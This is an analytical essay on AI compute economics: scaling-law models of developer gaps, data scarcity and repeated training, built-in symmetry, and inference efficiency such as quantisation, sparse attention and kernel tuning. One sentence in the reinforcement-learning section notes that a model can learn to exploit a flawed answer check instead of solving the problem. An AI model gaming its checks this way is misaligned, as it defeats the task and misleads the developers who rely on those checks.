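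loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is training compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no training can remove. At first the rich developer pulls ahead. But both models' losses are approaching 1.7, so the gap starts to close after about three years, even though only the rich developer's budget keeps growing.

A stall in hardware can be added to their model by setting the hardware improvement to zero:

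| Year | Gap in loss if hardware keeps improving | Gap in loss if hardware stalls from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The stall hurts the poorer developer more, because cheaper chips are one of only two ways she improves. The gap in year 10 is about two thirds wider than it would otherwise be, but it still closes eventually because algorithms keep getting better. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson tested a different case, in which investment stops growing after five years, and found that this makes little difference to the gap.

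A small gap in loss can still correspond to a large gap in ability. In year 10, the richer developer spends about $340 million on training, 340,000 times as much as the other developer. With γ at 0.454, that much extra compute multiplies the time horizon by about 320, even though the losses differ by only 0.09. This extrapolates well beyond the range of compute used to estimate γ, but it shows why Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are right to hedge. They concede that tiny differences in loss may correspond to large differences in capability, and that models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own data may not approach a fixed floor.

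Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by number of parameters rather than price, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to get a noticeable improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70 times as much again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a developer on a fixed budget has to wait 15 years for 70 times as much compute. Algorithms that improve threefold a year give the same boost in under four years, even if chip prices stop falling. Developers in that position would therefore put their effort into algorithms, provided they could keep finding better ones with the compute they had.

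### What developers did when compute ran short

Programmers have long had to cope with expensive machines. An MIT course on software performance cites the PDP-11, a 1970 computer that cost $20,000 and had 56 kilobytes of memory. Programmers had to plan their programs around such machines, and many programs fit only after intense tuning. Anyone short of compute has a reason to engineer this kind of efficiency, whichever AI method they use.

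AI researchers between 1960 and 1990 also built knowledge into their systems, because in most fields no general method worked with the computing power they had. This precedent would apply today to tasks that general methods cannot yet do affordably, but much less to tasks that they already do well.

The next shortage came when single processors stopped getting faster, and chip makers started putting several on each chip instead. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that this could sustain growth only if programmers found ways to divide each program's work among many processors. That is hard for much ordinary software. A program full of rules that depend on one another has to do many of its steps in order.

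Neural networks are mostly matrix multiplication, which splits easily into thousands of independent pieces. AlexNet, for example, was trained on two gaming GPUs in 2012. So the plateau in clock speeds probably helped general methods, by making parallel computation cheaper relative to sequential computation. Sutton wrote about the falling cost of computation in general, but after 2005 most of the benefit went to people whose methods could run in parallel.

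DeepSeek is a better example of developers under pressure. In October 2022, the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then offered the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, until the government banned that too a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. The training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which the company valued at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. The company noted that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

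DeepSeek's engineers saved compute in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers. The engineers also compressed what the model stores about earlier text, and they reserved part of each chip for communicating with other chips, which partly made up for the H800's slow connections. None of these changes adds knowledge about language, mathematics or any other domain.

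A month later, the company relied even less on human examples. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first studying human-written solutions. DeepSeek responded to scarce chips by reducing the computation a general method needed, and then used an even more general method.

The DeepSeek case is a limited test of prices because export controls restricted which chips the company could buy rather than making all chips expensive. Scarcity also didn't produce all of the ideas, since Google had published work years earlier on models that use only part of their parameters. By Salter's reasoning, a company with plenty of chips and a huge bill also wants to save compute. The reserved communication circuits are the clearest direct response to the controls because they address a weakness of the H800 in particular.

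In 2026, companies responded to higher rents mostly by changing how they bought compute. Some rented older chips, some booked capacity far ahead, and Anthropic paid a premium for short-term contracts. Customers moved to cheaper models. None of these responses replaced a learned system with hand-written rules. This fits the crossover model, since a 28% rise undoes less than nine months of falling prices. The evidence is weak, though, because a few months is too short to rebuild a system by hand, and many buyers presumably expected rents to fall again.

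### How much waste is left to remove

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, expect software, algorithms and chip design to supply the gains in performance after Moore's law. Their best-known example multiplies two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on a computer with 18 processor cores. A simple Python program takes about seven hours. The final version takes 0.4 seconds on the same machine and does the same multiplications and additions. Hennessy breaks the speed-up into four rounded steps:

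| Change to the program | Gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite it in C, a language closer to the machine | 50 | 50 |
| Spread the work over all 18 cores | 7 | 350 |
| Reorder the work so that data stay in fast memory near the cores | 20 | 7,000 |
| Use instructions that do several calculations at once | 9 | 63,000 |

A 63,000-fold gain is about 16 doublings, which would take hardware 39 years at Epoch AI's older rate. To get this gain, the programmer needs to know a great deal about the processor but doesn't need to know what the matrices represent.

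Developers of large models can't expect a speedup like this, because they already have most of it. Matrix multiplication is the most carefully tuned operation in AI, and even researchers who write in Python call libraries that experts have optimised for each chip. The final version in the example ran at about 40% of the processor's peak speed. If a training run already uses a third of the peak, perfect software would make it three times as fast, which is worth about four years of hardware progress, and real software would fall well short of that.

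The remaining gains are worth a lot of money. Going from 33% to 40% of peak speed cuts the compute needed for a job by about a sixth. A cut that size to Anthropic's whole bill for the third quarter of 2026 would save around $1.7 billion. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains of this kind to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns. The larger savings are probably in research code, which people run a few times and rarely have reason to tune while chips keep getting cheaper.

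## Does built-in structure pay again when data run short?

When data run short, built-in structure mostly does not regain its advantage in language models. When researchers fix the amount of text but don't limit compute, the best methods are general ones that use more computation on the same text. Built-in structure does better in physics and chemistry, where it can express an exact law, and its advantage there can even grow with scale.

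### Why compute can't simply replace data

The DeepMind researchers behind Chinchilla, who corrected an earlier scaling rule, published a formula in 2022 that treats the size of a network and the amount of training text as separate inputs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write it as:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that training can't remove. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

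If D can't grow, extra compute has to go into a bigger network. That shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the third unchanged, so the loss approaches a floor of E + B/D^β. With the constants DeepMind published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), a developer who has one trillion tokens gets:

| Parameters | Relative compute | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
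|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 2.03 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 1.94 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.90 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.18 | 1.87 |

Once the network has a trillion parameters, no amount of extra compute can cut the loss by more than about 0.03. Doubling the text would cut it by nearly as much.

The formula probably understates the problem for large models. Because its terms are separate, it implies that a shortage of text worsens the performance of small and large networks equally. Xu and colleagues trained networks with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that having less text worsened performance more in larger networks.

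### How much text is left?

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and for repeated training on the same text. The paper projected that language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

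The leading American companies don't publish how much text they use. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3, though other models generated some of them. Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of text is about eight times Alibaba's figure. Under Chinchilla's rule, text grows with the square root of compute, so using eight times as much text requires roughly 70 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes about three years, and training would use the whole stock around 2028. The low end of Epoch AI's interval moves the date to late 2026 or 2027, and the high end moves it to about 2030.

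New writing won't do much to relieve a shortage of data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of web text grows by only 3% a year.

### What built-in structure saves

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favors some solutions over others before the system has any data. A good one improves sample efficiency, which means the system needs fewer examples to reach a given level of performance.

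Suppose a program has to memorise the values of 1,000 positions in a board game, and the positions form 500 pairs of mirror images with equal values. The program needs 1,000 examples with no built-in assumptions, but only 500 if its programmer makes it treat mirror images as the same position. A Go board looks the same after eight different rotations and reflections, so building in those symmetries reduces the number of examples needed nearly eightfold.

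The programmer could also leave the program alone and add a mirrored copy of each example to the training set, which is called data augmentation. The program then needs the same 500 original examples but has to train on 1,000 positions, so the programmer uses more compute instead of collecting more data.

More data can't correct a false assumption built into a program. In chess, a position and its left-right mirror image are not quite equivalent, because castling works differently on the two sides of the board. A program that treats them as equivalent can never learn the difference, however many games it studies.

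*Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022) compares networks that had to recognise handwritten digits drawn on a sphere and turned to any angle. When training data were scarce, a network with rotation built in was more accurate than ordinary networks, although it had fewer parameters. Adding rotated copies of the training images did not help this network, as expected, but ordinary networks kept improving with more copies, and a large enough one roughly matched its accuracy.

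The best-known crossover of this kind is the Vision Transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and has to learn most of this from examples. Trained on 1.3 million images, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images the two were about level, and with 300 million the Vision Transformer did better. Its largest version also used about a quarter of the compute of the convolutional network it beat, so it had lacked examples on the small sets, not computing power.

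By the same logic, convolution should again be a good choice for anyone who has few images and can't get more. Language model developers, by contrast, have a great deal of text, but not enough for the compute they can now afford.

### Reading the same text many times

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on it repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023 and found that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, set out the formula they fitted:

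effective tokens = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/R))

U is the number of different tokens, and R controls how quickly repetition loses its value. Muennighoff's team put R at about 15 for ordinary language models. At that value, four passes through the text count as 3.7 times the original amount and 16 passes as 10.5 times, but the total can't exceed 16 times however many passes are made. Repetition is a very general technique because it requires no knowledge of language.

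Even that ceiling may be too optimistic. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute, and found that the models got worse after enough passes over the data. This is overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Bigger networks overfitted too, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The formula can't represent such a decline, and Muennighoff's team fitted it after leaving out most of the runs that overfitted.

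Kim's team then tried stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter a little towards zero at each training step. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the standard one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the networks grew.

Next the researchers trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks had a lower loss than the best they projected for a single network of any size.

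| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, projected for an unlimited network | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks, projected for unlimited members | 3.27 |
| Ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size, projected | 3.17 |

Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row, but that figure comes from curves fitted to other fitted curves. A more trustworthy result comes from an ensemble that was actually trained. Its five networks of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as standard training would with 3.75 times the text.

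Kim's team also made the ensemble more practical by using its eight networks to write extra training text for a single small one, which kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outscored a single model trained on all 73 billion.

Weight decay and ensembling build in no knowledge of grammar, meaning or mathematics, but they use a lot of compute. If each of the five large networks was trained on the text 16 times, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 11,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla's rule would allot to 200 million tokens. That much compute costs only about $350 at November 2026 rental prices, but applying the same multiple to 15 trillion tokens would cost about $2 trillion. Developers can get part of the gain for much less, but a shortage of data still makes cheap compute more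 valuable.

### A different training objective

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage. When no training data is repeated, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute to perform as well as autoregressive models.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. The autoregressive models did better at first but then overfitted. With 100 million tokens, they performed best after about 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. The team estimated R at about 500 for diffusion models, which would make 100 passes over a text about as useful as 91 times as much fresh text. They attributed the advantage to random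 masking, which gives the model a different prediction task each time it sees a passage.

That comparison used the standard weight decay for both kinds of model, a setting now known to be far too weak for autoregressive models on repeated text. In Xu and colleagues' replication with 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had the lower loss at the standard setting, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the large gap disappeared, and the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the autoregressive model 3.42. These two figures are not exactly comparable, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss.

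*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces the benefit mainly to randomly removing tokens, and reports that autoregressive models do as well or better with weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Xu's team also added some masking to a strongly regularised autoregressive model, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. So the new objective did help with scarce data, but mostly as another form of regularisation, which is also a general technique.

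### An open contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text. In the track with almost no limit on compute, the first entry was a single heavily regularised network with a loss of 3.402. A day later, averaging eight such networks cut the loss to 3.264, the largest single improvement in the track. By late April the record was 3.001. That entry ran for 68 hours on 32 H100s, used about 350 times as many chip-hours as the first, and would cost around $6,700 at November rental prices.

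*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), by the contest's organisers, describes a way to build such an ensemble with less computation. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns from the predictions of the previous one, and they use a small set of previously unused text to decide how much weight each copy gets. After 960 passes in total, the ensemble did as well as the contest's reference model would with 12.9 times as much text.

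People proposed every winning change, including new ways to connect layers, shuffle documents and average parameters. The contest therefore took plenty of ingenuity, but hardly any of it concerned language. This work resembles engineered efficiency, except that it saved data instead of compute.

Contestants had 100 million tokens, and a frontier model is trained on at least 100,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues expected the savings to persist with more data, but they were extrapolating from tests on up to 1.6 billion tokens. Nobody has publicly shown that a company with 30 trillion tokens could get a tenfold gain this way.

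### Should developers still choose the text?

Data filters contain human judgement about what is worth reading. One common rule keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight that includes "the" and "with". Patel and Han found that better text selection was very valuable at moderate scale, so it is a good example of engineered knowledge that improves results.

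Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering helps when text is scarce but compute is plentiful. They trained networks of different sizes on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest network did worse when trained on the raw text than on almost all of the filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Networks with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the raw text. Large networks also benefited from extra pages with their words in random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

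Filtering therefore looks like engineered knowledge that loses to a general method once there is enough compute, as Sutton would expect. Mohri's team project that training on the whole 240-trillion-token collection will beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. At November 2026 rental prices, that much compute would cost about $2.6 trillion. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, filters would remain in use for a long time.

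The result may not hold for every kind of model either. Mohri's team tested only dense networks, which use all their parameters for every token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit faster on repeated text. In its experiments, training once on all the text beat repeating a strictly filtered selection, but moderate filtering with some repetition was probably better than either. Mohri's team also expect that enough pages with false statements would do harm.

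### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting that shape from the sequence is a harder test for general methods, because laboratory data are scarce and scientists know a lot about molecular geometry.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 relied on biological and geometric knowledge. It looked up related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact. It kept a table of the relationship between every pair of amino acids. Its "triangle updates" compared those pairs in threes, since two amino acids that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. It was also built so that rotating the protein rotated the prediction in the same way.

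AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, dropped some of this built-in structure. It kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates but made less use of related proteins. The part that places the atoms no longer had rotation built in and instead learned to handle it from randomly rotated examples.

Apple's SimpleFold went much further. It is made of standard Transformer blocks, with no table of pairs, triangle updates or lookup of related proteins. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared it with other systems on two test sets, of which CASP14 is the harder. They used TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

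| System | Looks up related proteins | Triangle updates | Mean score, CAMEO22 | Mean score, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the most informative comparison, because it and SimpleFold both get their information about the sequence from a language model trained on proteins. SimpleFold is slightly ahead on one test and slightly behind on the other, so it seems to lose little by leaving out the triangle updates. AlphaFold 2's large lead on the hard proteins probably comes more from the related sequences than from the triangle updates, and those sequences are extra data as much as built-in knowledge. But the systems had different training sets, so the results in the table aren't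 conclusive.

SimpleFold's training data make the result weaker evidence for general methods. Wang's team had about 160,000 structures from laboratory experiments. Nearly all of the other roughly 9 million were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both have the geometry built in. Somebody had to build the geometry into a system before a plain network could learn from that system's output. Similarly, Stockfish's first networks presumably learned from engines with hand-written formulas.

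### Does symmetry still help at scale?

In two controlled studies, built-in symmetry helped even when data were plentiful. In the first, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained networks to predict how solid objects move when they collide. The laws of motion stay the same when the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, is rotated, shifted or reflected. They compared an ordinary Transformer with one that had these symmetries built in.

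When examples were scarce, the symmetric network did better, though data augmentation largely closed the gap if the ordinary network could train for enough passes. With practically unlimited data, the symmetric network still did better by a similar factor at each compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, so symmetry saved compute as well as data.

Brehmer's team counted operations rather than hours. They warn that two networks with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time, and that the symmetric network used the chips particularly inefficiently. Buyers pay for chip-hours, so the symmetric network might lose some of its advantage.

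Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. The designs with more symmetry improved faster as compute grew, whether the researchers counted operations or GPU-hours. The benefit of built-in symmetry therefore grew with scale, as did the benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Penalising a network for asymmetric answers, without building the symmetry in, did not have the same effect.

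These results count against the universal reading of the bitter lesson. Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the things a system should discover for itself, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude the opposite. Their evidence is limited because every network had to fit on one 40-gigabyte GPU. They also left out standard Transformers, which became unstable at larger sizes, so they did not compare the symmetric designs with the strongest general competitor.

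A symmetry of physics is also unusual among the kinds of knowledge that engineers build into AI systems, because scientists can state it in a line and it holds for every molecule. Neither is true of Deep Blue's 8,000 features or the rules of English. The people who build language models have no comparable law to build in.

### Making data out of compute

Developers can also generate more examples instead of trying to learn from fewer. The scenes of colliding objects in Brehmer's study came from a physics simulator, which can produce as many as someone is willing to pay for.

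Self-play does the same for games. The rules determine who won, so self-play needs only compute to produce correct results. Built-in knowledge that reduces the need for data is therefore worth no more than the compute it saves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero got more training data from its games by using the eight symmetries of the Go board. Its successor AlphaZero, which also had to play chess, didn't use them and still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go.

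Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems works in a similar way. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, then on average:

attempts per success = 1/p

A model that solves a problem half the time needs, on average, two attempts for each success, and one that solves it once in a million tries needs a million. If a model never succeeds, more compute produces no data. Learning whether an answer was right also gives little information, at most one bit per attempt and only about 0.08 bits if the model is right 1% of the time.

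The method also depends on a fast and reliable check. A computer can test a program in seconds, but nobody can check that quickly whether a business plan or a history essay is good. If the check has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of solving the problem. Some experience also has to be gathered in real time. A robot arm that needs ten seconds per attempt makes at most 8,640 attempts a day, however cheap its processor is.

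Synthetic text has no such check unless somebody adds one. Several studies have shown that a model trained only on its own output can get steadily worse. Mixing in the original text avoids this. Kim and colleagues had a model write extra training text for a new copy of itself, and the copy did better than the original. Since all the information came from the same 200 million tokens, the new text must have helped the copy learn more from them.

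Researchers have also tried to build useful structure into a model by training it on artificial data before any language. These data include strings of correctly matched brackets, which have nested structure as sentences do, and grids of symbols that change according to a hidden rule. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that this never did better than using the same compute to train on ordinary text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. When the artificial data came with extra compute, they helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

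Stern's team also reproduced an earlier result in which the grids reduced a model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 5.4%. The advantage disappeared when the models with and without grids both started from better initial parameters.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear example of his lesson. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they use a huge amount of computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, which comes from the text they imitate. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of researchers relying on what people know. In April 2025, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data were running out and that data from experience would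 eventually dwarf them.

His view relies on an unusually broad definition of human knowledge. Unlike the experts who wrote chess features, the people who wrote the web weren't trying to program a computer, and a network has to learn for itself what their text contains. But text has the weakness Sutton attributes to hand-built knowledge, because people produce it slowly and its supply doesn't grow when computing gets cheaper.

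The experiments with scarce text fit half of his forecast, since researchers responded to the shortage with more general methods rather than with rules about language. There is much less evidence that experience can replace human text altogether. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose further training used no human-written solutions, started from a model already trained on trillions of tokens, mostly written by people. An untrained model would have produced almost no correct answers to learn from, whereas AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a random game of chess eventually has a result.

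## Why does engineering for efficiency persist in deployed systems?

Engineering for efficiency persists because users run a model far more often than its developer trains it, and because a phone or robot has a fixed processor, memory and battery even as compute gets cheaper in data centres. Most of this work reduces the computation a general method needs without adding knowledge about its subject, so it usually helps general methods compete with hand-built systems.

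### Training once, running many times

A developer pays for training once, but every answer adds to the cost of running the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two together using standard approximations:

lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and S is the number of tokens the model reads and writes for its users. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes three times as many, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust each parameter.

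A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Serving 100 trillion tokens takes another 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much. Serving takes more compute than training once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 45 trillion here.

A smaller model costs less per token served but needs more training text to reach the same loss. With the constants DeepMind published for Chinchilla, these three models should perform equally well:

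| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Serving 100 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 14.0 × 10²⁴ | 20.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 40 billion | 34.5 trillion | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 16.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 billion | 219 trillion | 26.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 30.3 × 10²⁴ |

The 40-billion-parameter model takes about 30% more compute to train than the larger model but a fifth less over its lifetime. On H100s running at a third of their peak speed, at November 2026 rental prices, the larger model would cost about $53 million over its lifetime and the 40-billion-parameter model about $42 million. Shrinking the model further would be counterproductive, because the smallest model considered would need most of the world's usable public text for training.

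In a similar example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer who needs the quality of a standard 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens can save 28% of the compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. They also trained 47 small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that performance kept improving, but more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter training runs predict. The true saving in the table is therefore probably less than a fifth. Before training the model, the developer also has to guess how much people will use it.

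If the price of compute halves, the smaller model is still a fifth cheaper, but the saving in dollars also halves and pays for fewer engineers. Growth in use can make up for this. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a spending-management company, that show businesses' spending on tokens staying flat in August and September 2026 despite lower prices, so the amount that efficient serving could save did not shrink.

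### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. This saves time as well as memory, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format therefore divides a model's numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own 8-bit scale factor. A block whose largest number is 0.03 and one whose largest is 3 can then both use the full range of 4-bit values. The scale factors add half a bit per number, so a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 39, and fits on one H100 instead of two. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi et al., 2026) puts 4-bit arithmetic at two to three times the speed of 8-bit arithmetic.

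The rounding does some damage, especially to smaller models. Xin's team at Nvidia tested a model with 49 billion parameters on competition mathematics:

| Version of the model | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 46.0 |
| 4-bit, rounded only | 32.3 |
| 4-bit, retrained on example answers | 41.5 |
| 4-bit, distilled from the original | 45.6 |

In the last version, the 4-bit model learned to reproduce the original model's next-token probabilities after training on only about 0.3 billion tokens.

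The team also tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for mathematics and programming. Rounding cut its mathematics score from 63.5 to 58.7. Distilling it on programming examples alone raised the score to 62.0, as high as when the team used both mathematics and programming examples. The team recovered most of the lost score without using mathematics examples or writing mathematical knowledge in by hand.

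Distillation can also merge several models into one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to match them. Users never see the specialists, which are a step in making a general model.

### Less work per token

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small learned component called the router chooses which part of the network to use for each token. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses 16 billion of them to write a token and 8 billion to read one. If it read 90 trillion of the 100 trillion tokens in the example above and wrote the rest, it would need 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 2N approximation, an eighth as much as the 70-billion-parameter model. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that how much compute these models save over ordinary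 networks depends mainly on the share of parameters in use.

The unused parameters still take up memory. Storing 552 billion of them at 4.5 bits each takes about 310 gigabytes, so this kind of efficiency suits a data centre much better than a phone.

The 2N approximation also leaves out attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with earlier ones. In ordinary attention, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains how DeepSeek avoids most of this work. A small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the full calculation covers only the highest-scoring tokens. If it keeps 2,000 tokens out of a million, the full calculation covers 0.2% of the text. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes very little computation.

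DeepSeek's V3.2 model already worked this way. V4-Pro also compresses what it stores about earlier text, which at a length of one million tokens cuts the arithmetic for each new token to 27% of V3.2's and the stored data to 10%. V4.1-Flash keeps even less in its fastest memory, at 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token, which would come to 389 gigabytes for a million tokens.

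### New chips need new kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and experts tune the important ones by hand. Better chips create more of this work because the parts of a chip don't all improve at the same rate. According to *FlashAttention-4*, a web page about a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, matrix arithmetic became 2.25 times as fast between the H100 and the B200, while the number of units that calculate exponentials and the speed of shared memory stayed the same. Attention uses all three, so a kernel designed for the H100 can leave much of the new chip idle.

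*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) redesigned the calculation around these bottlenecks, which took months of manual work. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) made it another 7.3% faster on average, although one type of calculation became 1.5% slower. *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) had an AI agent work on the problem for seven days. The agent's kernels were up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own, though in some tests the difference was within measurement error.

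These percentages apply only to attention, so the gain for a whole model is smaller. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a broader measure: in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Better software probably explains part of that gain, and faster memory and 4-bit arithmetic on newer chips probably explain the rest.

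### Cheaper answers and more expensive models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how all these savings affect what customers pay. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

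| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | – | – |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep prices for these models close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year and credit the rest of the fall in open-weight prices, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. On a log scale, cheaper hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the total fall. It also accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, but this match is a coincidence.

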